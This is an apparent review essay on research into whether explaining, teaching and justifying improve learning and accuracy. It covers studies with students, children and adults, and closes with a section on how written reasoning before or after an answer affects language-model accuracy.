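An experiment by Fiorella and Kuhlmann (2020) gets closer to the cause by varying how students explain. College students studied a lesson on the respiratory system, then either restudied it or taught it on video by talking, drawing, or doing both. A week later, all three teaching groups did better than the group that restudied, and the students who both talked and drew did best. They also elaborated more in their explanations than the students who only talked. Drawing may have helped on its own, but students who only drew did no better than those who only talked, so the combination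 seems to matter.

*Why is Learning by Teaching Other Students Effective?* (Kobayashi, 2020) reviews five possible reasons why people learn by teaching. It finds some evidence that teaching makes people build knowledge and monitor their own understanding. The evidence is limited or mixed for the other three reasons, which are motivation, producing explanations and recall practice.

His own later experiment complicates the case for monitoring. Roscoe and Chi had suggested that tutors might learn from asking and answering questions as well as from explaining. To test part of this idea, Kobayashi (2022), in *Learning by Preparing Pedagogical Questions*, gave 180 first-year university students a short text about an equation that describes why people procrastinate. He assigned them at random to three tasks, each lasting 15 minutes:

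- 59 students wrote three questions, with model answers, to help another student learn the material.
- 60 students wrote three questions and answers to help themselves learn it.
- 61 students prepared to teach the material on camera without notes.

None of the students taught anyone before the test. Those who had prepared to explain averaged 8.34 points, compared with 6.85 for those who wrote questions for another student and 6.33 for those who wrote questions for themselves. The first group's lead over the second was about half a standard deviation. The difference between the two question-writing groups was small enough to be due to chance, so writing questions for another student had no clear benefit over writing them for oneself.

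Students who wrote questions for others reported noticing problems with their understanding more often than students who prepared to explain, but they understood the text less well. Across the experiment, students who reported more of this monitoring did not score reliably higher. More than half of the questions written for others called for inferences or examples beyond the text, but students who wrote better questions did not clearly do better on the test. Noticing a problem helps little unless the student then fixes it, and a student can write a good question about one part of the equation without studying the rest.

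Kobayashi also points out that writing questions and answers took up time that the other students could spend on the whole text. No group simply studied for a test, so the experiment can't show whether preparing questions is better or worse than ordinary studying. It does show that intending to help another student isn't enough to produce the full benefit of preparing to teach. Students who expect to explain a text have a reason to understand all of it, but they can write three questions without doing so.

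### Tutors in schools

Most of this research involves university students who spend a few minutes with a short text. School tutoring programmes are a more realistic test, because the tutors teach real children, often over many sessions. *An updated meta-analysis on the effect of peer tutoring on tutors' achievement* (Leung, 2019) pooled 16 articles and found an average effect size of 0.43 for tutors. The effects were larger in studies that assigned students to roles at random, which is the opposite of what we would expect if schools had inflated the gain by choosing their best or keenest students as tutors.

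A tutoring programme combines preparing, explaining and interacting, and may add training for the tutors and extra time on the subject. Fiorella notes that most studies compare the whole programme with conventional teaching, so they cannot show which part helps. An older child who tutors a younger one may also benefit from reviewing material she never properly learned.

*Examining the Academic Effects of Cross-age Tutoring* (Chang, Mauer and colleagues, 2025), the most recent synthesis, covers 32 studies in which older students tutored younger ones. The tutors gained about as much as the children they taught, with average effects of 0.39 and 0.33 respectively. Neither the number of tutoring sessions nor the subject made a significant difference to the results.

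## Does it matter who is listening and how much they know?

A school tutor explains to a child who knows less than she does, while a student who explains to herself has no listener. To find out what the listener contributes, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and change only who hears the explanation.

Rittle-Johnson, Saylor and Swygert (2007), in *Learning from explaining*, tested this with 54 four- and five-year-olds. An experimenter laid out six toy bugs in a repeating pattern, such as a green grasshopper, two blue spiders, another green grasshopper and two more blue spiders. The child had to pick the next bug from nine choices, matching both kind and colour. After each of six practice problems, the experimenter told the child the answer. The researchers randomly assigned the children to three groups of 18. One group repeated the answer into a tape recorder. Another explained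 to themselves how to work it out, also into a tape recorder, while the experimenter looked away. The third explained it to their mothers, whom the researchers had asked only to listen. Three mothers gave hints such as "What about the color?", so the researchers excluded their children from the study.

The children then solved two problems like the ones they had practised and two in which the missing bug was fifth in the row instead of seventh. A child who had only learned to copy the first bug would get the last two wrong.

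| What the child did in practice | Familiar problems right | Unfamiliar problems right |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the answer | 42% | 19% |
| Explained to herself or himself | 72% | 39% |
| Explained to mother | 75% | 64% |

Explaining helped with both kinds of problem. Having their mothers listen made no reliable difference to the children's accuracy on familiar problems, but raised it by 0.70 standard deviations on unfamiliar ones. That result is based on few answers, since each group attempted only 36 unfamiliar problems in all. The children who explained to their mothers got about 23 right, compared with 14 for those who explained to themselves, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

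It is also unclear what the mothers changed. Children who explained to their mothers mentioned the pattern in 61 percent of explanations, compared with 43 percent for children who explained to themselves, but that difference could be due to chance.

A mother is not a weaker audience, since she could see the bugs and could easily have solved the problems herself. The experiment suggests that having a listener can help, but it can't show whether the listener's ignorance helps.

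Rittle-Johnson and colleagues point out that somebody, usually the experimenter, was listening in nearly all experiments on self-explanation. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to self-explanation may therefore come from having an audience.

### Explaining to a partner or to oneself

Other comparisons of explaining with and without a listener have had mixed results. In *Interactivity*, Kobayashi (2019) describes a 1997 experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which students prepared to explain material to a partner or to themselves, and then explained it. Those who explained to a partner were better at applying what they had learned to both similar and very different problems. But in Bargh and Schul's 1980 research, students who taught someone face to face learned no more than students who thought aloud while they worked.

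Roscoe and Chi found the opposite of Coleman's result. In *Tutor learning*, university students read a text about the human eye and either tutored another student, explained the text on video, or explained it to themselves. Those who explained to themselves understood the text much better than the tutors (d = 1.13) and the students on video (d = 1.64). However, the groups also differed in timing, because the students explaining to themselves did so while studying the text and the others did so afterwards.

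Kobayashi suggests that preparation accounts for the disagreement. In the studies where a listener helped, students knew in advance that they would have to explain. Bargh and Schul did not tell their students beforehand, and neither did Roscoe and Chi. This fits the finding that giving a lecture helps students more if they studied in order to teach than if they studied for a test. But Kobayashi noticed the pattern after the fact, in five studies that differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested it by varying preparation and audience in the same experiment.

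### Imaginary listeners

In early experiments on learning by teaching, students usually taught someone they could see and talk to. In many recent ones, they speak to a camera or write their explanation, so any benefit from the audience has to come from imagining one. Researchers use the term "social presence" for how much an explainer perceives the recipient as a real person. Speaking to a camera might create more of it than writing does.

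In *Gaining from explaining*, Hoogerheide, Deijkers and colleagues (2016) tested this with 129 Dutch undergraduates and a text on syllogistic reasoning, which means judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. One group studied for a test and then restudied the text. The other two studied in order to explain it, and then either typed an explanation for imaginary students or recorded one on video. Each group had six minutes for restudying or explaining. The students took one test immediately and another after a delay.

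| Second activity | Average score (of 56) | Advantage over restudying (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Restudied the text | 22.0 | |
| Explained in writing | 23.5 | 0.19 |
| Explained on video | 25.3 | 0.43 |

Only the advantage of video over restudying was statistically reliable. The video and writing groups did not reliably differ, and the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for writing to a large one for video. The subtitle's claim that learning improves from explaining on video and "not from writing" therefore goes too far. None of the activities made a difference on problems that required students to apply the material in new ways.

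The students on video did speak more as if to another person. Words such as "you" and "we" made up 5.4 percent of their explanations, compared with 2.2 percent of the written ones. That is consistent with a stronger sense of an audience, but people generally use these words more in speech than in writing. The writers were also at a disadvantage because they felt shorter of time. They rated whether they had had enough time at an average of 2.9 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.1 for the students on video.

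Jacob and colleagues tried to strengthen the sense of an audience in written explanations. In *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?*, some students wrote their explanation in a messenger chat that showed the recipient's profile picture and a message asking for help, while others used a plain text editor. The chat group used more personal language but did no better on the test.

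Students who explain material to a real listener can even do worse than students who restudy it. *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction* (Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues, 2021), a review of 25 articles, describes two experiments in which students studied an example of how to find a fault in an electrical circuit. Some then explained it over a webcam to a person who only listened, some recorded an explanation for an imaginary student, and some studied the example again. Those with a real listener did worse than those who restudied, by 0.70 standard deviations on unfamiliar problems in one experiment and 0.60 overall in the other. Those who imagined a listener did about as well as those who restudied.

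Lachner and colleagues conclude that teaching tasks should not create too strong a sense of an audience. The evidence for this is thin, because students with real listeners did not reliably differ from those with imaginary ones in either experiment. The material may have mattered more than the listener. Nearly all the experiments in the review where the material was a procedure, such as finding faults, found no benefit from any kind of teaching.

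According to the review, explaining to nobody seems to help most with difficult concepts. In one experiment, students who explained a hard text on the immune system were better at applying it than students who only recalled it, but explaining an easier text on reproduction gave no such advantage. It also helps to explain before the studying is over. Students who explained a text about engines between two study periods remembered more than those who explained at the end, apparently because they noticed what they had not understood and could work on it in the second period. Students also need to know something before they start, since those who know almost nothing have little to explain.

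### Showing a puzzle to a person or a computer

Thinking about an audience takes effort that might otherwise go into the problem. In *Social audiences can disrupt learning by teaching*, Herberg, Levin and Saylor (2011) used the Tower of Hanoi to test for this effect. In this puzzle, people move a stack of rings from one pole to another, one ring at a time, without placing a larger ring on a smaller one. Adults first solved the puzzle with three rings. They then silently demonstrated it to a picture of either a young man or a computer with a camera, and were asked to imagine that the man or computer was learning from them. Finally, with the picture gone, they solved a harder version with four rings.

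The 22 people who had demonstrated to the man needed more moves on the harder puzzle than the 22 who had demonstrated to the computer. In a second experiment, the researchers gave everyone the best first move. The two groups then needed about the same number of moves, but those who had demonstrated to the man took longer.

People pointed at the rings and poles about three times as often for the man as for the computer, and those who pointed more did worse afterwards. Pointing alone did not explain this, because people who had to point whenever they heard a beep, with no audience, did as well as people who just repeated the puzzle. Herberg and colleagues propose that working out what another person needs to see uses up attention, so people learn the moves but not the strategy behind them.

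Both pictures stood for a learner who did not know the solution, so the experiment compares a human with a machine, not a novice with an expert. It also differs greatly from ordinary explaining, because people who are not allowed to speak cannot give reasons, and giving reasons seems to be the part of explaining that helps. The worse performance showed up as extra moves in one experiment and extra time in the other, so the result would be more convincing if someone repeated it with a measure chosen in advance.

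### Listeners who respond

A live listener can also ask questions, look puzzled or get something wrong. To see whether this matters, Kobayashi took the experiments from his earlier meta-analysis, added two more, and sorted them by whether students taught directly (face to face, with or without questions) or indirectly (through a video or a written explanation). The comparison groups had all studied without expecting to teach.

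| What students did | Average effect (g) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared to teach indirectly | 0.27 | 18 |
| Prepared to teach face to face | 0.50 | 10 |
| Taught indirectly without having prepared for it | 0.23 | 2 |
| Prepared and taught indirectly | 0.48 | 12 |
| Prepared and taught face to face | 0.84 | 4 |

An effect of 0.84 would put the average student who taught face to face at about the 80th percentile of the comparison group, against the 68th for one who taught indirectly. But the figure comes from only four comparisons, and their results vary far more than chance would produce, so Kobayashi's confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93 looks much too narrow. The studies also differed in their students, texts and tests. He found only two experiments that compared the two kinds of teaching directly. In both, students who taught face to face did better than those who taught indirectly,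 but in one of them, Roscoe and Chi's, students who explained to themselves did better still.

A listener may help partly by asking questions that expose gaps in the explainer's knowledge. Questions cannot account for the whole benefit, because in some studies a listener helped without asking or answering any.

Kobayashi also considers what explainers learn by watching the other person. Okita and Schwartz found that tutors who taught a pupil and then watched the pupil take a test understood the material better than tutors who taught it repeatedly. Suppose Ana tells her brother that both sides of an equation have to match, and he then writes 15 in the blank. His mistake might mean that she never explained what to do with the number after the blank, that she isn't sure herself, or only that he wasn't listening. Kobayashi doubts that inexperienced tutors can usually tell which, especially while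 they are explaining.

### Computer pupils

A third possibility is that people try harder for someone else's sake. Chase and colleagues called this the protégé effect in 2009, after an experiment with a teachable agent, a computer character that students instruct. According to Kobayashi, some students believed they were teaching the character, while others treated it as an avatar of themselves. Those who believed they were teaching learned more deeply. They also spent more time on learning activities, so the character may have helped simply by getting them to study longer.

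That result is useful for a teacher who wants students to study more, but it doesn't show that explaining to a pupil is a better use of the same hour. Lachner and colleagues add that students usually instruct these characters by completing diagrams or answering multiple-choice questions, and often receive feedback on their work. Both make the activity quite different from explaining something to a person.

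Language models let students teach a computer in ordinary conversation. In *Teach2Learn* (Baidya and Pandey, 2025), 87 students on introductory programming courses taught a simulated beginner how to read files with Python. The students answered the same exam-style questions before and after teaching.

| Course | Average before | Average after | Said they understood better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, mostly biology and psychology students | 57.0% | 68.0% | 76% |
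| Autumn, mostly electrical engineering students | 44.1% | 43.5% | 64% |

Neither change in scores was statistically reliable. The study had no comparison group, and about a quarter of the students in each course did not complete the second survey, so the averages may have shifted because different people answered. Baidya and Pandey suspect that many of the engineering students guessed at the end, since they received extra credit just for finishing. Nearly two-thirds of these students said they understood the topic better, even though the group's scores did not improve. Studies that rely only on people's own reports of whether explaining helped could easily find a benefit that a test would not.

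A model playing a beginner also isn't really a weaker audience, because it knows far more about Python than the students do. Baidya and Pandey found that a model simply told to act as a student often led its teacher to the answer, so they wrote an 11-step prompt to keep it confused. The prompt did not always work. In one exchange they reproduce, the simulated beginner claims to be unsure, then supplies four lines of working code that open a file, read a line, print it and close the file, so the human teacher only has to suggest a loop.

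### Listeners who know less

To test whether explaining to someone less knowledgeable makes people more accurate, researchers would need to have students study the same text and explain it for the same length of time. Some would explain it to a beginner, some to a person who knew as much as they did, and some to an expert. The researchers would then test the explainers.

Experiments of this kind have not become part of the research on learning by teaching, where researchers nearly always give every student who teaches the same sort of listener. Fiorella and Mayer's students, for instance, all lectured to an imaginary beginner. Such experiments can show whether teaching a beginner is better than studying, but not whether a beginner is a better audience than anyone else.

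Lachner and colleagues mention one result that might count against explaining to beginners. In a study of secondary-school students learning about photosynthesis, explaining to an imaginary fellow student helped only those with little confidence in their ability. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the more confident students saw themselves as teaching someone less capable, and that people share less information when they feel superior to the recipient. Lachner and colleagues say future experiments will have to test this. Another possible explanation is that the confident students had less to learn.

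Some experiments vary what explainers are told about the listener's knowledge. Kobayashi cites two, by Zufferey and colleagues in 2010 and Ray and colleagues in 2013, as evidence that people learn more from explaining when they have information about what the listener knows. This suggests that adapting to a listener is useful, whatever the listener's level. Other research in this area measures how much the listener learns, when the question here is about the explainer. For example, Renkl worked on an experiment with 30 pairs that gave half the tutors information about what their pupils already knew, to find out whether the pupils would learn more.

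*Anticipating Potential Tutees' Failures in Understanding* (Kobayashi, 2023) comes closest to testing whether thinking about a listener's ignorance helps. Kobayashi gave 88 Japanese undergraduates a short text on how to estimate a population's standard deviation from a sample, and 15 minutes to prepare an explanation for a high-school pupil who had never learned about standard deviation. He randomly chose 43 of them to think first about where the pupil would get stuck. None of the undergraduates taught anyone before they were tested.

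The text states that a sample's standard deviation tends to be smaller than the population's, and that dividing by one less than the number of observations corrects for this. It doesn't explain why the sample's is smaller. A student who imagines a pupil asking why might realise that she doesn't know, and might then work out that a sample's values lie closer to their own average than to the population's.

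The students who anticipated difficulties averaged 4.02 out of 8, and the others 3.38. The effect size was 0.31, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.73, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably.

Kobayashi did find a reliable benefit of about 0.9 points after adjusting for how much of the text students covered in their notes and how many ideas of their own they added. He concludes that anticipating a pupil's difficulties helps under certain conditions. The adjustment makes this conclusion hard to accept. Students wrote the notes after he had told them what to do, and those who anticipated difficulties covered slightly less of the text and added slightly fewer ideas. If thinking about the pupil took time away from the notes, adjusting for the notes removes part of that disadvantage from the comparison.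 The unadjusted difference includes it, so that is the relevant one for a student deciding how to spend 15 minutes.

Fewer than half of the students who were supposed to anticipate difficulties wrote any down, which may have made a real benefit look smaller. Because both groups were preparing to teach the same beginner, even a clear result would have shown only that it helps to think about what a beginner doesn't know, not that it helps to have a beginner as the audience.

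### Having to justify a judgment

Nearly all of these experiments measured later accuracy. Research on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's views to others, provides more evidence about immediate accuracy. In a typical experiment, people read evidence and make a judgment, and some of them know they will have to defend their judgment to someone afterwards.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found no general benefit from accountability. It tends to make people think harder and more self-critically if they learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience believes. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reached their judgment than in what it was, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

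When people know what the audience thinks, they can simply agree with it instead of thinking the question through. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they said. Tetlock showed in a 1983 experiment that timing matters. People judged a defendant's guilt from written evidence, and those who never had to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict were just as biased, but those who knew from the start did not show this bias.

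Lerner and Tetlock's last condition is that the audience should be reasonably well informed, which counts against the idea that a weaker audience is better. A plausible reason is that someone who expects her listener to spot a bad argument has to find the flaw first, an incentive she lacks if the listener can't tell good arguments from bad ones. A beginner may still help by forcing her to spell out steps that an expert would let her skip. Research on accountability does not settle which effect matters more, because its audiences are usually there to evaluate a judgment rather than to learn.

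Thinking harder doesn't always produce better answers either. When people predict a student's grades from how many hours he studies, irrelevant details about his life make their predictions less extreme, as if the details were evidence. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who had to justify their predictions were more affected, apparently because they tried to use everything they had been told.

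## When does explaining make people less accurate?

Having to justify a prediction can make people rely on irrelevant details. But when people try to explain several cases, they may instead settle on a general rule and overlook details that matter in the exceptions. Psychologists call this overgeneralisation.

### A rule with exceptions

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tried to produce this mistake in the laboratory. They had 240 people learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were called Dax and which were called Kez. Each description gave the vehicle's colour, one feature that suggested a hot or cold climate, and three features unrelated to the category, such as the number of doors. People guessed the category, learned the right answer, and then had seven seconds to study the vehicle. While studying, some had to explain aloud why it might be a Dax or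 a Kez, while others said whatever they were thinking. Everyone repeated the ten vehicles until they got all of them right or reached 15 rounds.

People could work out a vehicle's category in two ways. No two vehicles had the same colour, so they could memorise that the blue one was a Dax and the cyan one a Kez, or they could notice that Daxes suited cold places and Kezes hot ones. This climate rule always worked for half of the people. For the other half, the researchers swapped the climate features of one Dax and one Kez in each round. The table shows four of the ten vehicles, with the climate features of the blue and cyan ones swapped.

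| Vehicle | Category | Feature without exceptions | Feature after a swap | Answer from the climate rule after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Dax | Drives on glaciers | Drives in jungles | Kez (wrong) |
| Red | Dax | Heavily insulated | Heavily insulated | Dax |
| Cyan | Kez | Drives in jungles | Drives on glaciers | Dax (wrong) |
| Lime | Kez | Used on safaris | Used on safaris | Kez |

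Suppose a woman has already worked out the climate rule when she reads about a blue vehicle that drives in jungles. She guesses that it is a Kez and learns that it is a Dax. If she is thinking aloud, she can say "so the blue one is a Dax" and try to remember it. If she has to explain why it is a Dax, the colour doesn't help, because there is no obvious reason why a blue vehicle would be one. She might say that jungles get cold at night, or start looking for a rule about doors and seats. In the next round the blue vehicle may be back on its glacier, which seems to confirm the climate rule. As long as she relies on that rule, she will get two vehicles in ten wrong.

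When the rule had exceptions, the explainers took longer to learn the categories than the people who thought aloud (d = 0.38). In that case, 52 percent of the explainers never got through a round without a mistake, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. The explainers seemed to learn slightly faster when the rule always worked, but that difference could be due to chance.

Afterwards, the researchers tested people on one feature at a time. The explainers made fewer mistakes about the climate features and more about the colours, whether or not the rule had exceptions. So explaining changed what people learned even when it didn't harm their overall performance. Both groups spoke aloud and had the same time for each vehicle, so neither talking nor time can account for the difference. But a computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings, so nobody could check whether the explainers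 were really talking about climate while they learned.

Williams and colleagues found the same kind of harm when 164 people learned which of ten imaginary individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality both predicted giving. In one version, younger and more outgoing people gave rarely, while older and quieter people gave often. Some participants explained each individual's behaviour while studying, and others expected to explain it later. Explaining made no difference when the patterns always held, but when each pattern had two exceptions, those who explained while studying made more mistakes (d = 0.54).

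The exceptions in this experiment stayed the same throughout, so people could have memorised them by name. By the second round, the explainers were getting more exceptions wrong than the comparison group, and they still were in the fifth and last round. They did no better on the individuals who fitted the patterns. Williams and colleagues suspect that people switched between the two patterns when one failed, without giving up on patterns.

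### Learning one thing at the expense of another

Overgeneralisation is one result of a broader trade-off. People who explain may learn more about what they are explaining and less about everything else. In a 1991 experiment by Needham and Begg, which Williams and colleagues cite, people who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems were better at solving new problems of the same kind than people who tried to memorise the solutions, but worse at remembering the original examples. In 2014, Legare and Lombrozo found that preschool children who explained how a device worked were better at applying the mechanism to a new task, but remembered less about details such as the colours of the parts.

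Forgetting a colour seldom matters, but the harm is more serious when a student needs to learn both concepts and procedures. In 2011, Berthold and colleagues had college students work through an online module on tax law. Some answered questions about why the rules worked as they did, and others took notes. The students who explained wrote more about the underlying principles and understood the concepts better than the note-takers, but they were worse at carrying out the procedures.

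The explainers had also done fewer calculations while studying, which may account for the result. A student who spends ten minutes on why the law lets a business deduct its costs has ten minutes less to practise working out the tax. Explaining would therefore look helpful on an exam about concepts and harmful on one made up of calculations, even though the student knows the same things in both cases.

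### Explaining a belief and ignoring the evidence

Explaining can also draw attention away from evidence. Kuhn and Katz (2009) asked children to predict the outcomes of an experiment. Some also had to explain why they thought each factor would or wouldn't make a difference. Later, these children were less likely than the others to support their claims with evidence. They tended to describe how a cause might work and to ignore data on whether the cause and the effect occurred together.

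Suppose a girl believes that music makes plants grow faster. If someone asks her why, she may say that the sound shakes the leaves and wakes the plant up. She then sees records of 20 plants, and the ones grown with music are no taller than the ones grown without it. The records count against her belief, but her explanation still makes sense to her, and she may give it as her reason for keeping the belief.

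Adults also seem to judge explanations partly by whether they describe a mechanism. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* reports five experiments in which people judged how good an explanation was, or whether one thing caused another. Information about a mechanism affected their judgments of explanations more than their judgments of causes, while the strength of the statistical relationship had more effect on their judgments of causes. Asking "why?" may therefore encourage people to look for a mechanism when they should look at the data.

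The children in Kuhn and Katz's study were also defending their own predictions, which were often wrong, and this may have made them more attached to those predictions. Either account could explain the result. The study measured how children supported their claims, not whether the claims were true, and a child can give a poor reason for a correct belief. But a child who ignores data is unlikely to correct a false belief.

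Explaining a belief doesn't always have this effect. In *When children can explain why they believe a claim*, researchers asked half of the children to give reasons for how sure they were about something an adult had told them. This made no clear difference to how well the children could suggest a test of the claim. The younger children often gave no reason, or an implausible one. Children who could explain why they believed the claim suggested better tests, but they may have been better at reasoning already.

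### Putting insight problems into words

These experiments measured what people learned. Puzzles can show whether explaining affects immediate accuracy, because people can explain their thinking while still solving them.

An insight problem is one that most people can solve but tend to get stuck on until they see it in a new way. In one example, a prisoner in a tower has a rope that reaches only halfway to the ground. He divides it in half, ties the halves together and escapes. He splits the rope lengthwise, but people usually picture him cutting across it, which wouldn't add any length.

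In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) gave students six minutes to solve each of six insight problems, and interrupted them after two minutes for a minute and a half. During the break, some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and others did a crossword. Those who wrote solved 35.6 percent of the problems, compared with 45.8 percent for those who did the crossword. In a second experiment the figures were 37.3 and 47.5 percent. Students who worked without a break solved 51.2 percent, so the crossword group had not done better because of the rest. A few students wrote down the correct answer to one problem during the break without realising it.

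In both experiments, the students who had to write were already slightly behind before the first interruption in each problem. These differences were too small to be reliable, but they suggest that students may have worked differently because they knew they would have to describe their approach.

Schooler and colleagues then asked students to think aloud while they worked, without asking them for reasons. This made students worse at insight problems but not at problems they could solve step by step. In the last of the four experiments, the difference between students who thought aloud and those who didn't was 35 percentage points on insight problems and less than two on the others. The researchers propose that solving an insight problem depends on a memory search that people aren't aware of and can't describe. In their account, people who have to keep talking concentrate on what they can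 put into words, which is usually the approach that isn't working.

One result fits this account less well. In the last experiment, some students received a hint to try a new approach if they felt stuck. Thinking aloud lowered these students' scores by 22 points on insight problems and 29 on step-by-step ones. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint led students to treat ordinary problems as if they required insight, but they had not predicted this. They also chose the three insight problems for the last two experiments because these had shown the largest effects earlier, so the 35-point difference probably exaggerates the effect on insight problems in general.

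Later researchers have disagreed about whether the effect exists. Fleck and Weisberg found no harm from thinking aloud, either with a single insight problem (2004) or with several (2013). In *Verbalization and problem solving*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) noticed that at least two of the three insight problems in the key experiments required people to picture objects in space, while the step-by-step problems were mostly verbal. Talking might interfere with picturing things, whether or not the problem requires insight.

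To separate these possibilities, they gave 80 students 32 problems, eight of each of four types. Half the students thought aloud and half worked in silence. The table shows how many problems the students who thought aloud solved less often than the silent students.

| | Insight problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Spatial** | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| **Verbal** | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Thinking aloud slightly hurt performance on spatial problems and slightly helped it on verbal problems. The effect did not depend on whether a problem required insight. Most of the effects were small, and only three of the 32 problems individually showed a reliable difference.

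The most recent experiment found much larger effects. In *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) gave 120 students one problem each and up to ten minutes to solve it. Half had to move one line in a five-line drawing of a deer to make the deer face another way. The others had to replace the letters in a sum with numbers so that the arithmetic was correct. Some students worked in silence, and others had to say what they were thinking and explain their procedure.

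| Problem | Solved in silence | Solved while explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Deer (insight) | 57% | 13% |
| Letter sum (not insight) | 30% | 80% |

The result for the letter sum is some of the clearest evidence that explaining can improve people's immediate accuracy. Such sums have many steps, and saying each one aloud may help people keep track of the numbers they have already ruled out. But the study used only one problem of each type and 30 students in each group, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other problems.

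There is better evidence that talking can interfere with problems people need to picture than that it interferes with insight in general. Macchi and colleagues conclude that explaining interferes with insight, but their deer puzzle is spatial and their sum is not, so their experiment has the same weakness that Gilhooly and colleagues found in the earlier one.

### Feeling less certain

So far the question has been whether people give the right answer. Calibration is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 70 percent sure of each of a set of answers, about 70 percent of them are correct.

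Suppose a man answers ten questions about household machines, is 90 percent sure of each answer and gets six right. He then tries to explain how the machines work, finds that he can't, and becomes only 60 percent sure of each answer. His confidence now matches his results much better, but he still has six right if he hasn't changed any of his answers.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do the "illusion of explanatory depth". They had people rate their understanding of something, try to explain it, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Someone who felt sure they knew how a zip works, for instance, might find that they couldn't say what makes the teeth lock together. Trying to explain it revealed a gap in their understanding but didn't fill it, as happened when Feynman tried to prepare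 a freshman lecture.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that trying to explain one thing also makes people feel they know less about unrelated things. A fall in confidence therefore doesn't always mean that someone has found a particular gap in their knowledge. Someone who fails to explain how a zip works may become less confident about a subject she understands well. This improves her calibration if she was overconfident about both, but worsens it if she was right to be confident about the second.

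Explaining doesn't always lower people's opinion of their understanding, either. Most of the engineering students who taught Python to a simulated beginner felt they understood it better afterwards. This may be because the beginner sometimes supplied the answers, whereas people who try to explain a zip on their own get no help.

Lower confidence can lead to better answers if it makes someone look up what she doesn't know. The improvement then comes from the new information, so she has to be able to find it.

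### When to expect benefit or harm

Explaining is more likely to help when there is a general rule to find. Most of the experiments that found benefits from self-explanation used material from mathematics and science, which have many rules with few exceptions. English grammar is less regular. Wylie and colleagues found in 2010 that adults learning English as a second language spent much longer on grammar examples when they had to explain them. They became better at stating the rules, but no better at using them correctly.

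Sometimes it is right to ignore exceptions. If nine measurements lie on a straight line and the tenth is a misreading, a student who explains the line and disregards the tenth will make better predictions than one who tries to account for all ten. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about learning from noisy observations. But a learner often can't tell whether an exception is an error or a fact she needs to remember.

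Feedback also matters, particularly when people explain their own answers. Without it, they may justify their mistakes, as many of the five-year-olds in Siegler's experiment did. Explaining is safer when people's answers are mostly right. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, high-school boys who gave a reason for each move in fairly easy problems did better on harder ones afterwards.

Finding out the right answer isn't always enough, though. In the vehicle and charity donor experiments, all participants were told the answer every time, and the explainers still made more mistakes when there were exceptions. They learned which category was correct but not that they should stop relying on the rule. It may help to have people explain why a tempting answer is wrong. Siegler and Chen (2008) asked children to predict what would happen in experiments on water displacement. Those who explained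 both the correct outcome and why a common prediction was wrong did better on new problems than those who explained only the correct outcome.

The effect of explaining also depends on whether the explanation draws attention to what the test measures. Questions about principles helped the tax students understand concepts but made them worse at procedures, and other questions can have the opposite effect. In a 2006 study by Große and Renkl, students who had to compare the steps of two solutions to a mathematics problem understood the material less well than students who studied the solutions without explaining them.

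In 2011, Nokes and colleagues compared two kinds of question with high-school students studying worked examples in physics. One kind prompted students to fill in the reasoning the steps left out. The other prompted them to identify what new information each step gave them, so that they would revise what they already believed. The students who filled in the missing reasoning were better at using the procedures on new problems. The researchers thought this was because the examples left out the reasons for many steps, while few students had wrong beliefs to correct.

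## Does producing an explanation make a language model more accurate?

Like the students who solved the letter sum, language models do better on problems with many steps when they write the steps out. Researchers can study why more easily in models than in people, because they can turn off a model's written reasoning, replace it with other text, or train copies of the same model on different explanations. The explanations in these experiments aren't written for a particular audience, so any benefit comes from the explaining itself.

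### Before the answer or after it

A model's explanation can change its answer only if it comes first. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, write the two possible orders as pairs of steps. If x is the question with its instructions, c the explanation and y the answer, the model does one of the following:

- Explanation first: generate c from x, then y from x and c.
- Answer first: generate y from x, then c from x and y.

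When a model answers before it explains, the answer doesn't depend on the explanation. If the explanation corrects the answer, the correction is a second answer, and the first one is still wrong.

An instruction to explain afterwards can still affect the answer, because it is part of the prompt. Sin and colleagues asked 13 models to solve problems from nine tests, either by answering directly or by stating the answer immediately and then justifying it. The second instruction made the answers more accurate in 99 of the 117 combinations of model and test. Users can stop the model as soon as it has answered and keep the improvement, so writing the justification doesn't contribute to it.

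Llama-3.3 made one of the largest improvements, from 20 to 29 percent on a mathematics contest for schoolchildren. But the average improvement of 16 percent is relative to each model's starting score, so a rise from 3.6 to 4.3 percent on a harder contest counts as a 20 percent gain. On simple word problems, only six of the ten open models improved. It is also unclear whether some other change of wording would work as well as mentioning a justification. The result resembles Tetlock's finding that people judged evidence with less bias if they knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict, though the cause is probably different.

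### Which tasks gain from written reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, which became popular in 2022, researchers show a model a few problems with worked reasoning or tell it to think step by step. Early results were uneven. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that examples with reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, from 20.9 to 36.6 percent on multiple-choice questions about everyday life, but only from 3.0 to 3.1 percent on school mathematics problems.

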